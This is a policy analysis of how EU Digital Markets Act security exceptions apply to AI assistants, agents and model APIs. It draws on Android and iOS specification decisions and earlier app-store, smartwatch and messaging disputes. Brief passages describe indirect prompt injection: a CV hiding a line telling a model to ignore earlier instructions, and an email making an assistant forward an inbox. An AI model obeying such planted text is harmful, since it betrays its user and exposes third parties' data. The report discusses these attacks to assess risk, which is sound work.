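# Which security objections from the EU platform debate apply to AI assistants and model APIs

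## The three kinds of access that a mandate can require

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, places duties on the largest digital platforms so that other companies can compete with them. Some of those duties require a platform company to open parts of its system to outsiders, including direct rivals. Platform companies have long argued that this endangers their users, and in 2026 the dispute reached AI assistants. Companies that run AI models could make much the same argument if a law required them to serve their competitors.

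### The DMA and its gatekeepers

The DMA binds only gatekeepers, which are companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated for a named service. Ten categories of service can qualify a company for designation, including operating systems, web browsers, search engines, messaging services, cloud computing and virtual assistants. The company must have a significant impact on the EU market, its service must be an important gateway between businesses and users, and its position must be entrenched or about to become so. The law presumes that a company meets these conditions if it passes certain numerical thresholds. The company must have yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years running, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last of those years, and it must offer the service in at least three member states. The service must also have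 at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the three years.

By early 2026 the European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* listed 23 services from seven companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The list included Android and iOS but no virtual assistants. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* explains that the Commission can also designate services that miss the numerical thresholds, as Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services did when it began investigating them. It designated both on 8 December 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services*, and Amazon's cloud arm said it would appeal. A newly designated gatekeeper has six months to comply. A breach can cost it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% if it repeats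 the offence.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), but that status carries no DMA duties.

### What Articles 6(7), 6(4) and 7 demand

Article 6(7) covers operating systems and virtual assistants. The gatekeeper must give outside providers, free of charge, "effective interoperability" with the same hardware and software features that its own services can use. Interoperability means that two products can exchange information and use it to work together as intended. For example, if Google's own assistant wakes when the user says a certain phrase, a rival's assistant must be able to do so too.

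Article 6(4) requires gatekeepers to let users install apps, and whole app stores, from outside the gatekeeper's own store. An app installed this way may ask the user to make it the default. Apple's systems used to allow no outside app stores. The European Commission's *DMA Review*, a 2026 assessment of the law's first two years, lists Aptoide, AltStore and the Epic Games Store among those that have since launched there, and developers can now offer iPhone apps from their own websites. Article 6(4) can get an AI assistant onto the phone, but what the assistant can do there depends on Article 6(7).

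Article 7 requires a gatekeeper to connect its messaging service with another provider's, on request and for free, so that users of either can write to each other. The gatekeeper must also preserve the level of security it gives its own users, including end-to-end encryption, which keeps a message unreadable to everyone except sender and recipient. The duty applies first to text and files sent between two people, then to group chats within two years of designation and to voice and video calls within four. It currently covers Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger, and the European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* gives September 2027 as the deadline for calls on both. The first two outside services connected to WhatsApp in November 2025.

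CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. Its *DMA* (2022) calls the Article 7 duty horizontal because it connects services of the same type, and the operating-system duty vertical because an app depends on the system it runs on. All three articles let the gatekeeper take some protective measures under strict conditions.

### Assistants, agents and the models behind them

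An AI assistant, such as Google's Gemini, is a service built on an AI model that answers users and can act for them on a device or online. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, apps or websites. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* (Bostoen and Krämer, 2025) distinguished fairly clearly between assistants, which mostly replied inside a chat window, and agents, which kept working after a single instruction. That distinction is now less clear, since Gemini on an Android phone can both answer a question and order dinner.

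Most assistants rely on a model that runs on its provider's servers. Outside software reaches such a model through a model API, an interface that receives requests and returns the model's outputs. Providers also use a safety layer, meaning any measures that limit harmful use, such as training, filters, customer checks and monitoring. For instance, a provider may train the model to refuse certain requests and also filter its inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls combining safeguards in this way "defence-in-depth", which limits the damage when any single safeguard fails.

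Nearly every argument about assistants brings up indirect prompt injection, in which an assistant follows instructions contained in text it reads while working. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system to do this.

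### Device access: a rival assistant sends an email

Device access is a rival assistant's access to the functions and data of a phone's operating system. Suppose a friend texts to ask which flight to meet, and the phone's owner tells a rival assistant to email the answer. The assistant has to wake when the owner says its name, read the friend's message, find the booking in the owner's emails, and get the email app to send a reply. On an Android phone, Google's operating system controls whether a rival assistant can do each of these things smoothly, or at all.

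The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which explains its July 2026 decision on Android, sorts the features an assistant needs into four groups: starting the assistant, gathering context, acting in apps and settings, and using the phone's computing resources. Before the decision, many of the key features were available almost exclusively to Gemini, and Android reaches around 60% of European mobile users. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a 2026 working paper from the economics think tank Bruegel, treats much the same access points as decisive for whether an assistant can function on the phone.

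So the outsider receives personal data, potentially including anything on the screen or within range of the microphone, and the power to send, order, change or delete things in the owner's name. A weather app with permission to read the phone's location gets far less.

The gatekeeper raises the objection, and it usually has its own assistant to promote. In June 2026 Apple said that it would not offer its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, reported Apple's complaint that the Commission's reading of the DMA would force it to give any assistant "direct access" to user data without "essential protections". Apple said that it had designed a solution, to be phased in over 18 months, and that the Commission had rejected it. A Commission spokesman replied that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption,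 and that nothing in the DMA stopped it from launching the product. As Chan reported it, the complaint does not identify the missing protections, so nobody can test it until Apple does. The parity duty covers features that the gatekeeper's own services can use, so on the face of the text, Apple could also avoid sharing a feature with rivals by withholding it from its own products in Europe.

If device access goes wrong, the phone's owner suffers first, through leaked messages or an action the owner didn't want. The owner's friends and colleagues can suffer too, because the phone holds their messages and nobody asked for their consent.

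### Service access: an agent shops on a retailer's site

Service access is an agent's access to another company's app, website or messaging service. For example, an agent might buy the week's groceries from a supermarket's website, using the site as a person would. The early agents that Bostoen and Krämer described, including prototypes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, captured an image of the screen, identified what was on it, then clicked and typed. They needed no special interface or permission. An agent therefore often has service access until the retailer blocks it, so a mandate would largely work as a ban on blocking.

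The agent can use a customer's account, including the saved address, order history, and stored payment card, and can commit the customer to a purchase. It gets little information that the retailer does not already show that customer.

Here the objection comes from the company that runs the site or app, which may be Amazon, a gatekeeper for its marketplace, or a regional supermarket that the DMA doesn't cover. Its concerns may not all be about security. Bostoen and Krämer warn that if consumers come to depend on a few agents, the agents' providers could steer demand towards their own or affiliated services, and shops have good reason to fear that. When something goes wrong, the customer may end up with far more of a product than they wanted or with a fraudulent charge. The retailer has to handle the returns and disputed payments, and other shoppers lose out if automated buyers buy up the stock.

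None of the three articles gives an agent a general right to shop on a retailer's site. Article 7 does open a service to outsiders, but only to other messaging providers. The Android decision comes close to granting service access, although it does so by requiring Google to open the phone. It covers screen automation, which lets an assistant operate apps in a separate virtual window while the owner does something else. In the Commission's example, an assistant reads a shopping list and then orders each item in a supermarket's app. Because the assistant is acting inside another company's app, the supermarket may have security concerns about its shop that would remain even if Google's concerns about the phone were answered.

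### Model access: a company builds on another's model

Model access is a customer's or rival's access to an AI model through its API. For example, a travel company might sell a trip-planning tool that runs on a model it pays an AI developer to use. When a traveller asks a question, the company's software sends it to the developer's servers and gets an answer back. The model stays on those servers, and the safety layer around it can stay there too.

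The travel company receives the model's output, which lets it use the model's abilities for purposes that the developer did not choose and may not see clearly. Personal data mostly flows in the opposite direction from device access, because the travel company sends travellers' questions to the developer.

A developer's objection would therefore be more about misuse than stolen data. A customer could use the model for fraud or computer break-ins, harming people who have no dealings with either company. A rival with enough of the model's outputs can also train its own model on them to acquire some of the original's abilities, which is called distillation. This takes business from the developer, and it may also matter for safety if the new model lacks the original's safeguards.

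The case for a mandate is that providers of agents can depend on other companies' models. Bostoen and Krämer point out that these providers can use openly released models or reach models through an API, and that a provider whose access deteriorated would struggle to build a state-of-the-art model of its own. They nevertheless judged in July 2025 that the DMA covered enough. Its ten categories don't include AI models, but they do include operating systems, and the phone's operating system was the likeliest chokepoint. Meta, Qualcomm and three regulators gave their study support or input. The Commission's 2026 review proposed no change to the law, though the Commission will assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. Article 6(7) would then apply to features controlled through the assistant, but it is less clear whether it would apply to the underlying model. The designation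 of the two cloud services in December 2026 does not by itself bring a model API under Article 6(7), which is written for operating systems and virtual assistants.

So these articles do not currently require any company to open a model API. Their duty about devices does, however, cover the compact models, such as Gemini Nano, that come with Android phones and run on the phone itself. The Commission counts these models as part of the operating system, and Google must let rival assistants use them on equal terms with its own services.

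### Why the same objection needs a separate test each time

The risk from indirect prompt injection depends on the kind of access. On a phone, a malicious email could lead a rival assistant to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger, which is serious. But the gatekeeper's own assistant reads the same inbox, so only the risk that the rival adds counts against the rival. A supermarket without its own agent can compare outside agents only with human shoppers, who also get tricked. To the supermarket, the attack looks like a properly logged-in customer placing an order. With a model API, the malicious text arrives inside the API customer's product, and the damage depends mainly on what that customer has allowed the model to do, so selling access to one more company changes the risk rather little.

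The kinds of access also differ in how far consent can justify the risk. A phone's owner can reasonably accept some risk to their own photographs, but cannot accept it on behalf of the people who write to them. A travel company's consent will not protect the victim of a fraud committed with the model. The available safeguards differ as well. An operating system can control an assistant's access to data, a shop can ask its customer to confirm a large order, and a model developer can watch for suspicious patterns of requests, but none of them can easily provide the others' safeguards.

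A company with a rival product to protect may still be right about a danger, and a real danger may call for much less than refusing access. The test is whether the objection justifies refusing the particular access in dispute, setting a condition on it, or neither.

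## What EU law accepts as a security objection

A gatekeeper that wants to refuse access, or attach a condition to it, must find a ground in the DMA. The law's full text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), has separate, differently worded exceptions for the duties to open app installation, operating systems and messaging, rather than a single security exception. A company could therefore cite users' privacy when another messaging service asks to connect, but could struggle to cite it when a rival assistant asks to read the screen.

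### How the exceptions differ

| Article | What the gatekeeper must open | What its measures may protect |
|---|---|---|
| 6(4) | Installation of outside apps and app stores | "the integrity of the hardware or operating system"; also users' security, but only through measures and settings "other than default settings" |
| 6(7) | Features of an operating system or virtual assistant | "the integrity of the operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features" |
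| 7(9) | A messaging service | "the integrity, security and privacy of its services" |

Article 6(7) governs a rival assistant's access to a phone, and its exception, the integrity clause, mentions only integrity. Article 6(4) also allows the gatekeeper to offer security protections, but only ones that users choose for themselves. On this wording, Apple could give iPhone owners a setting that blocks apps from outside its store, if it could justify the setting, but it could not turn the setting on by default.

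The messaging rules give security the most weight. They include the exception in Article 7(9) and a duty to preserve the existing level of security. Article 7(6) also allows the Commission to extend a deadline if the gatekeeper shows that it needs the time to maintain that level. Article 6(7) has no such provision, which weakens a request like Apple's for 18 months to phase in its solution for Siri AI, although the Commission can set its own dates when it specifies how a gatekeeper must comply.

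Some duties that matter to assistants have no integrity clause. Under Article 6(9), for example, users can authorise an outside company to have continuous, real-time access to the data they have generated on a gatekeeper's service. A gatekeeper that thinks this is dangerous has to rely on other laws, such as data protection law. Article 10 allows exemptions on grounds of public health and public security, but only the Commission can grant them.

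### Strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified

The integrity clause matters only if the duty applies. Apple (2026), commenting in May on the Commission's draft measures for Android, argued that the draft went beyond the features available to Google's own services. For example, it would have required Google to let users create their own wake words for an assistant, which Google did not appear to offer in its own services. If Apple was right, Google could refuse without a security argument. An adviser should settle whether the duty applies before considering security, because the answer does not depend on how risky the feature is.

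Where the duty applies, all three articles require the gatekeeper's measure to be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the gatekeeper must duly justify it. The DMA doesn't define "integrity" or any part of this test, so their meaning has to come from the ordinary sense of the words and the rest of the law. For example, if a gatekeeper barred rival assistants from operating other apps because a hijacked assistant might change the phone's security settings, it would have to show that the ban was strictly necessary and proportionate.

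A ban is strictly necessary only if it prevents a harm to the system's integrity that no milder measure would prevent. A ban covering every app would fail this test if the operating system could keep assistants out of the security settings instead. Pointing to a weakness that the gatekeeper's own assistant shares is also not enough.

Proportionality depends on how much a safeguard burdens use of the assistant. Asking the phone's owner to confirm a password change takes a few seconds, while asking them to confirm every tap would make the assistant pointless. Article 8(1) requires the gatekeeper's compliance to be effective, so a safeguard that gives the rival access in name only is unlikely to pass.

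The gatekeeper must justify its security measures. Article 8(1) requires it to "ensure and demonstrate" compliance, so a rival does not have to prove its assistant harmless before the gatekeeper has explained the danger. The gatekeeper could justify a measure by demonstrating an attack and showing that the measure stops it. It does not have to wait for the attack to harm someone, since the security clause allows measures that keep access from compromising the system.

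A gatekeeper can introduce a measure and defend it afterwards, or ask the Commission to assess it under Article 8(3). The Commission can also issue a specification decision, which is binding and spells out how one gatekeeper must meet a duty. It must send the gatekeeper preliminary findings within three months, invite comments from third parties, and decide within six months. The measures it specifies must also be proportionate. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, which could well include the discovery of a new type of attack.

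### The Commission's narrow reading of integrity

The Commission set out its view of integrity in March 2025, in a specification decision on Apple's iOS. The decision required Apple to give other makers' smartwatches, headphones and similar devices access to iPhone features that its own accessories already used (European Commission, *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025*, 2025). It did not assess whether Apple had broken the law, and it imposed no fine. A parallel decision dealt with how Apple handles developers' requests for access.

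Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, quotes the main steps of the reasoning. In paragraphs 102 and 103, the Commission distinguished integrity from security and privacy, citing the DMA's legislative history. In its view, lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as justifications, and settled on integrity only.

The final text supports this, because the same lawmakers did include security and privacy in Article 7(9). The limits of integrity are less clear. In computing, integrity usually means that nobody has altered a system or its data without permission, while confidentiality means that nobody has read data they should not see. If a malicious email makes a rival assistant change the phone's security settings, that is clearly an integrity problem. If the email makes the assistant forward the inbox to a stranger, the phone still works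 as before, so integrity may not be affected.

A gatekeeper could answer that its system depends on sandboxing, which keeps each app out of other apps' data, and that breaking this separation damages the system's integrity. Apple describes sandboxing as an integrity protection. The argument seems strongest where a new form of access would weaken the separation for every app on the phone, and is weaker where the owner has deliberately given access to one assistant.

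The Commission also found that a gatekeeper cannot justify a measure merely by saying that outsiders cannot be trusted because they are not the gatekeeper (paragraphs 112 and 113). Trust is a subjective judgement that nobody else can verify. *Apple’s EU interoperability order founded on narrow view of ecosystem ‘integrity’* (Crofts, 2025) likewise reports that the Commission wanted integrity to be "objective". The Commission's reason, given in paragraph 122, is that without verifiability "the gatekeeper retains broad discretion to abuse its power".

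Many objections can meet this requirement if the gatekeeper makes them specific. It is not enough to say "We don't know this company", but a gatekeeper can object that the company's assistant sends screen contents over an unencrypted connection, because an outside laboratory can check that. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), a post by two Google security executives, argues more generally that third parties lack the incentives that Google and phone makers have to keep devices safe. Apple makes a similar argument. The incentives may well differ, but the argument applies to every outsider, whatever its product does, so on the Commission's reasoning it cannot justify a restriction by itself.

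Paragraphs 66, 75 and 603 concern who may have access. The Commission found nothing in Article 6(7) that limits the types of app, product or use that can benefit, as long as Apple has the feature for itself. It also would not let Apple choose among third parties, reasoning that examining each one would bring back the case-by-case inquiry into effects on competition that lawmakers had rejected. This reasoning is less convincing for security than for competition, because checking whether an assistant encrypts its traffic requires examining that assistant but not the market.

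The July 2026 decision on Android is hard to reconcile with all this. It lets Google offer five features only to third parties that meet what the European Commission calls "certain privacy, security and integrity standards", and so accepts two grounds that the Apple decision had excluded. A Wolters Kluwer analysis calls this a "blatant contradiction". It says the more likely explanation is that the Commission sees the risks of AI agents as different in kind from those of a smartwatch. When the analysis appeared, the Commission had published its measures for Android but not its full reasoning.

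The Apple decision is therefore an unreliable guide to which harms count, at least for assistants. Its refusal to accept distrust alone as a security objection is a more reliable guide, because Google must apply objective and non-discriminatory criteria to everyone who asks for the five features.

### The claimed conflict with cybersecurity law

Apple complained in May that the draft Android measures used such a narrow reading of the integrity clause that it became "practically meaningless". The draft relied heavily on users' consent and confined vetting of developers to Google's own app store, although apps from elsewhere would get the same access. Apple argued that the clause protects the operating system as a whole. The text supports this, since nothing in Article 6(7) makes the protection depend on where an app came from. The final measures allow more vetting than the draft did. Kleidermacher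 and Liderman acknowledged "positive progress" in August but still objected to what they described as several security loopholes.

Both companies also argue that opening the phone would conflict with other EU laws. The most important is the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software. Apple cites the Act's requirements to limit a product's attack surface (the points where an attacker can try to get in), protect the integrity of stored data, and process only the data the product needs for its purpose. Kleidermacher and Liderman add the rules on radio equipment, which apply to phones and address network protection, privacy and fraud. They quote the testing company DEKRA, which sees a "direct conflict" over AI agents because the DMA opens powerful functions while the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to minimise a device's exposure.

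However, a duty to limit the attack surface still allows interfaces. Google has already built many of these functions for Gemini, so the objection has to rest on the risk that outsiders' access would add. The limit on data depends on what the product is for. Any company's assistant needs to search the owner's emails to find a flight booking, but it has no obvious need for the owner's photographs.

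Apple also cites the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to protect those models from attack. Apple says broad access to data and phone functions would create new ways to misuse such models. Because the requirement applies only to models in that class, a gatekeeper that relies on it has to show that the model in question belongs there, which may be difficult for a compact model that runs on a phone.

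The European Commission answers that the EU's privacy and security rules, in particular its data protection law (the GDPR) and the Cyber Resilience Act, "continue to apply". This answer has a firm basis in Article 8(1) of the DMA, which requires gatekeepers to meet their DMA duties in ways that comply with the GDPR and with legislation on cybersecurity, consumer protection and product safety. Lawmakers evidently expected the laws to apply together. The Android decision also leaves the exact technical implementation to Google, so Google can look for a design that satisfies all of them.

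Article 8(1) also prevents the gatekeeper from building an interface that breaks data protection law, even if a leaked inbox falls outside the integrity clause. The rival assistant's provider must obey that law too. Under a narrow reading of integrity, the gatekeeper can therefore still raise privacy concerns, but it must tie them to a particular legal requirement.

The Commission's answer does not address what happens if no design can satisfy both laws, and Article 8(1) does not rank them. A gatekeeper that claims such a conflict should have to identify the feature and the requirement, and show why no workable design can satisfy both laws. Apple's submission is evidence against such a conflict, because it proposes a design that Apple considers both safe and effective. In this design, called mediated access, the operating system carries out a rival assistant's request itself without handing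 over the underlying data or controls. If mediated access would count as effective interoperability, the conflict is between cybersecurity law and one way of providing access; otherwise, Apple's argument becomes considerably stronger.

In its 2025 recommendations on the DMA, Apple also proposed a general proportionality test that would expressly include safety, security and privacy, and asked lawmakers to repeal or completely overhaul Article 6(7). The proposal is consistent with the Commission's view that the article does not protect those interests, though a company can ask for clearer wording without accepting that reading. The Commission's 2026 review proposed no such amendment.

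### What the courts have and have not decided

On 8 July 2026 the General Court of the European Union, which hears challenges to Commission decisions at first instance, dismissed Apple's attempt to have Article 6(7) declared inapplicable. Apple had argued that the article was disproportionate and infringed fundamental rights, especially the company's right to property. The court did not rule on that argument because Apple had raised it in the wrong case (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026).

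Under EU law, a company that challenges a decision addressed to it can also challenge a general law, but only if that law is the decision's legal basis or has a direct legal connection with it. Apple was challenging its designation as a gatekeeper, which the Commission had based on Article 3. Article 6(7) sets out what a gatekeeper must do after designation, and the court found no direct connection between that article and the designation decision.

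The court rejected Apple's objection that it could not test Article 6(7) until the Commission accused it of an infringement. A gatekeeper can ask the Commission to assess its plans, and if the Commission responds with a specification decision, the gatekeeper can challenge both that decision and Article 6(7) itself, even if no one has found a breach. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026) adds that Apple could appeal on points of law within two months and ten days of notification.

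So the judgment endorses neither the Commission's reading of integrity nor Apple's. FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026) also accepts this, although FSFE, a free-software charity, had intervened in the case against Apple and welcomed the result.

Challenges to specification decisions could decide the matter. Apple has brought one over iOS. FSFE, which has permission to join that case, described it as open in July 2026. Alphabet and Google Ireland brought another on 28 September, Case T-639/26, which asks the General Court to annul the Android decision in whole or in part, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). Such challenges do not suspend a decision unless the court orders it, so Google has to keep preparing for the August 2027 deadline.

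A court could uphold Article 6(7) and still find that the Commission has read "integrity" too narrowly. Until a court rules, a regulator should test each objection under both the Commission's reading and a broader one. Many objections will fail under both, because a milder measure would work or because the gatekeeper's own assistant carries the same risk. If the result depends on the definition, the regulator should say so, because a later judgment is most likely to overturn that part of its decision.

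### Which AI services the duties cover

Article 2(12) defines a virtual assistant as software that processes a user's demands, tasks or questions and, on that basis, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". An assistant that sends emails and orders groceries clearly fits this definition. A chatbot that only answers questions from its own model fits less well, but few leading products are still that limited.

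So far in Article 6(7) disputes, the providers of AI assistants have been the ones seeking access. If an assistant were designated, its provider would also have to give others access to the features the assistant controls. It could then invoke the integrity clause, which expressly covers virtual assistants. Article 6(3) would also require it to show users a choice of main providers when they first used the assistant.

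Amazon's and Microsoft's newly designated cloud services, through which both companies offer AI models, come under the DMA's duties in June 2027. Article 6(6) will prevent the companies from restricting users' ability to switch between services accessed through the cloud. Article 6(10) gives business customers access to the data they generate through their use, and Article 6(13) bars disproportionate conditions for ending a contract. These provisions could help a company move its AI product to another cloud, but they do not require Amazon or Microsoft to supply a model to a rival. Article 6(12) requires fair terms of access, but only for app stores, search engines and social networks.

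Rivals may nevertheless try to use Article 6(7) against a cloud provider. Its first sentence refers to operating systems and virtual assistants, but its second covers companies whose services are provided "together with, or in support of, core platform services", which include cloud services. The features it opens need not be part of an operating system. A company offering models on Microsoft's cloud might therefore demand the same hardware and software features that Microsoft's own model services use there. Apple reads the article as covering only designated operating systems and virtual assistants, and the integrity clause partly supports that reading because it mentions both but not clouds. The rivals' argument is untested, and even if it succeeded, it would more likely give them access to the features around a model than to the model itself.

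A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic does not need the integrity clause to refuse a competitor access to its model API, because none of these duties covers model APIs as such. The competitor could still turn to ordinary competition law, which Article 1(6) of the DMA leaves in force. Article 1(5) stops national lawmakers from placing further duties on gatekeepers to make digital markets fairer or more open to competition, but it does not stop them from regulating a developer that is not a gatekeeper.

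A mandate for model APIs would also need a new exception. When a customer uses a model to defraud strangers, the API works as intended and nobody has altered the developer's systems, so the integrity clause would do little to help the developer. Even Article 7(9), the broadest of the three exceptions, protects the integrity, security and privacy of the gatekeeper's own services, which the victims may never have used.

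## Objections raised before AI assistants, and what followed

The dispute over AI assistants follows three earlier ones. Apple objected to allowing iPhone apps from outside its store, and to giving other makers' watches and headphones the same access as its own. When lawmakers decided that messaging services should connect with each other, independent cryptographers objected along with the industry.

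Landis, Bietti and Park (2025), in *“Security vs. Interoperability” Arguments*, examined 14 EU competition cases in which authorities had required products to work together, and sorted the security concerns by the kind of work needed to open the system. An iPhone can already run outsiders' apps, so Apple mainly has to decide which ones to allow, and the concern is about vetting. Two encrypted messaging services have no connection until engineers build one, so the concern is about engineering. Watches and headphones raise both concerns. Technical reasoning can sometimes settle whether a secure connection is possible, but whether a company's vetting needs to be so strict depends more on how much risk the company accepts elsewhere.

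### Apps from outside Apple's store

Before the DMA, iPhone owners could install only apps that Apple had reviewed for its App Store. Opponents of opening the iPhone to other stores feared malware. Google made the same argument in its American dispute with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, telling the Supreme Court that rival stores "might be full of harmful content", including malware that scams or extorts users.

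An advert might lead someone to a website that offers a copy of their bank's app. The copy shows a convincing login page and sends whatever they type to a thief. Sandboxing would keep the fake app out of the real app's data, but it can't stop the person from typing in their password. A reviewer who notices that the app comes from the wrong company can block it.

Under Apple's safeguard, Notarization, an iPhone will install an outside app only if Apple has checked and signed it. Landis and colleagues describe the check as less involved than App Store review, though it includes all the security requirements in Apple's guidelines. The operator of an outside store also needs Apple's approval, and must agree to keep out malicious apps and handle government requests to remove apps. So an outside store can choose which apps to offer, but only from those Apple allows to run.

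The main complaint about Notarization is that it gives Apple a great deal of control over its competitors. A company that guarantees security can use that role to charge developers for access or to keep competitors out, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the price is justified. Under the terms that Landis and colleagues examined, developers who chose outside distribution paid €0.50 for each user's first install of the year above one million. An app with three million users would have cost its developer €1 million a year, even if nobody had obtained it from Apple's store. Updates counted as installs, so sending out a security fix could trigger the charge.

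Apple justified its fees by citing its developer tools and the security benefits of Notarization. But charging for updates works against security, and a regulator can accept Notarization without accepting Apple's fee for it. Apple's EU fees have kept changing under pressure from regulators.

Apple also notarises Mac software, but that process is automated and much more limited than the one for iPhone apps, and developers can then distribute their software from a website. Mac developers pay $99 a year for Apple's developer programme. iPhone developers pay this too, on top of other substantial fees. A Mac may well hold the same emails, photographs and passwords as its owner's phone. Phones may still deserve stricter checks, since they go everywhere with their owners, but Apple would need to say which threats justify the difference.

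Some of Apple's other restrictions were harder to justify on security grounds. Apple required developers to sell digital goods inside apps through its own payment system, generally for a 30% fee, and said this kept transactions secure. It had different rules for physical goods, although paying for them is just as risky as paying for digital ones. It also required every iPhone browser to use WebKit, Apple's engine for turning a website's code into a page. Apple's developer documentation did not explicitly give security as the reason for this rule, but others did. According to Landis and colleagues, nobody has shown that WebKit is more secure than other engines. The rule may have added risk, because one serious flaw in WebKit could affect every browser on the phone. Apple now allows other engines in the EU, subject to its approval.

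Japanese lawmakers required Apple and Google to allow outside app stores. They did not require the companies to allow downloads straight from a developer's website, partly because of security and safety concerns.

Landis and colleagues compared rules and incentives but did not count infections, so their study cannot show whether people who use outside stores encounter more malware. Apple checks the apps in both channels, so it is well placed to find out, and anyone judging its objection should ask for the rate of malicious apps in each. A low rate outside the App Store would not show that Apple could safely drop Notarization, because the apps counted would all have passed that check.

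### What a watch can learn from a phone

In December 2024 the Commission began consulting on its proposals for iOS, and Apple published a warning, *It's getting personal*, the same day. The paper is mostly about Meta, which had made 15 requests for access to iPhone technology. Apple argued that if it had to grant them all, Meta's apps could read an iPhone owner's messages and emails, see every phone call, scan their photos and log their passwords.

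The harm would begin when the phone passes data to Meta's app. The app would then send the data to Meta's servers, where Meta would combine it with what it already knows to build a profile it can profit from. Apple says that it processes data on the device wherever possible, while other companies may prefer to move it to their servers. Meta replied that Apple's privacy arguments had "no basis in reality", according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns of Privacy Risks in EU's DMA Interoperability Requirements*.

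Meta's reply did not answer the point about servers, and that point is plausible for any company that earns money from personal data. However, Apple was describing the combined effect of granting every request exactly as Meta had asked, which the Commission did not order. Its March 2025 decision covers nine connectivity features, according to the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*. They include automatic pairing and switching headphones between devices. None of them gives a general right to read the owner's photographs, files or stored emails.

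Two of the nine do involve sensitive data. Apple listed its notification service and "Wi-Fi networks and properties" among the technologies that Meta wanted, but did not explain how either could cause harm. A notification may contain a private message or a login code. If the watch maker's app copies it to a server, the maker can read it, and so can anyone who breaks into the server. Encrypting the original message doesn't help, because the phone has already decrypted it for display. A list of saved Wi-Fi networks can show that the owner has visited a particular clinic, hotel or employer. The passwords would also let someone onto other people's networks.

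The European Commission required Apple to give other makers' devices the same notification functions as the Apple Watch. Until then, only Apple Watch owners could see pictures and attachments in their notifications, reply using the options shown, and choose which apps' notifications appeared. Other watches evidently received plainer notifications already, so some message text was leaving the phone before the decision. The decision therefore added less risk than the phrase "access to notifications" suggests. Letting owners choose the apps should improve privacy, since they can keep their bank's login codes off the watch.

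Before the Wi-Fi measure, only Apple's devices received the networks saved on an iPhone. Apple must now share them, including the passwords, with other makers' devices, under the same user controls and permissions that it applies to its own. A new watch can then join its owner's home network without anyone typing the password. Apple's concern is stronger here, because a watch needs only the password of a network within reach, not a history of everywhere its owner has been online. A phone could share each network only when the watch was in range of it. Whether that would satisfy the decision depends on what Apple's own watches receive, since other makers' devices must work equally well.

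Equal treatment also limits how Apple can warn people. The decision bars Apple from giving other companies' products more cumbersome settings or adding extra steps for their users. This stops Apple from frightening customers away from rival products. But two watches can show the same permission screen, and the owner cannot tell from it that one might keep notifications on the device while the other sends them to an advertising company.

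Apple raised a similar concern about its assistant. It wrote that if a user asks Siri to read out their latest WhatsApp message, Meta or other companies could indirectly gain access to the contents. It also wrote, "No one is in a position to understand the full risks". The example is weak against Meta, because WhatsApp has already decrypted the message on the user's phone, but stronger against an unrelated company. The claim about unknown risks also weakens Apple's case, because showing that a restriction is necessary requires understanding the risk it would prevent.

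Apple has itself shown that an outsider can sometimes use a function without receiving the data behind it. It introduced its fingerprint reader, Touch ID, in 2013 and opened it to developers the following year. A banking app can have the phone check a fingerprint and receive the result, while the fingerprint stays in a protected part of the phone that even Apple cannot read. This approach doesn't work for notifications, because a watch cannot display a message without receiving it.

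Opening a system can also expose weaknesses that were already there. Apple's devices exchange files over direct Wi-Fi using Apple's own protocol, in which researchers have found vulnerabilities. The Commission proposed that Apple either open this protocol or support Wi-Fi Aware, a public alternative based on it. Landis and colleagues argue that if the safety of Apple's protocol depends on outsiders not knowing how it works, users might be better off with the public one.

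There is also some evidence that rival devices can be connected securely. *WatchWitch* (2025) describes an app that connects an Apple Watch to an Android phone. The researchers worked out how the watch communicates, aimed to match Apple's level of security, and let the owner use the watch without any company's cloud servers. The app supports only some of the watch's features, and a research project does not show how a commercial watch maker will treat its customers' data.

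Apple's warning and the Commission's decision both came before the new access, so neither contains evidence of what followed. Neither includes measurements of leaks from watches that already received notifications, which would have been a sensible place to start. An independent laboratory could record what a watch maker's app sends to its servers and compare that with what the maker tells its customers.

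### Why encryption is hard to keep across two services

In 2022, while the EU was finalising the DMA's text, an article carried by Columbia Engineering described a consensus among cryptographers that keeping messages encrypted between apps would be "difficult, if not impossible". The digital-rights group EFF favoured interoperability in general, but wanted the security problems of encrypted messaging addressed before the EU enforced the requirement, and expected that work to take years. Eric Rescorla, an expert on internet security protocols, was more positive in Educated Guesswork's *End-to-End Encryption and Messaging Interoperability*, but thought some of the EU's deadlines were unreasonable.

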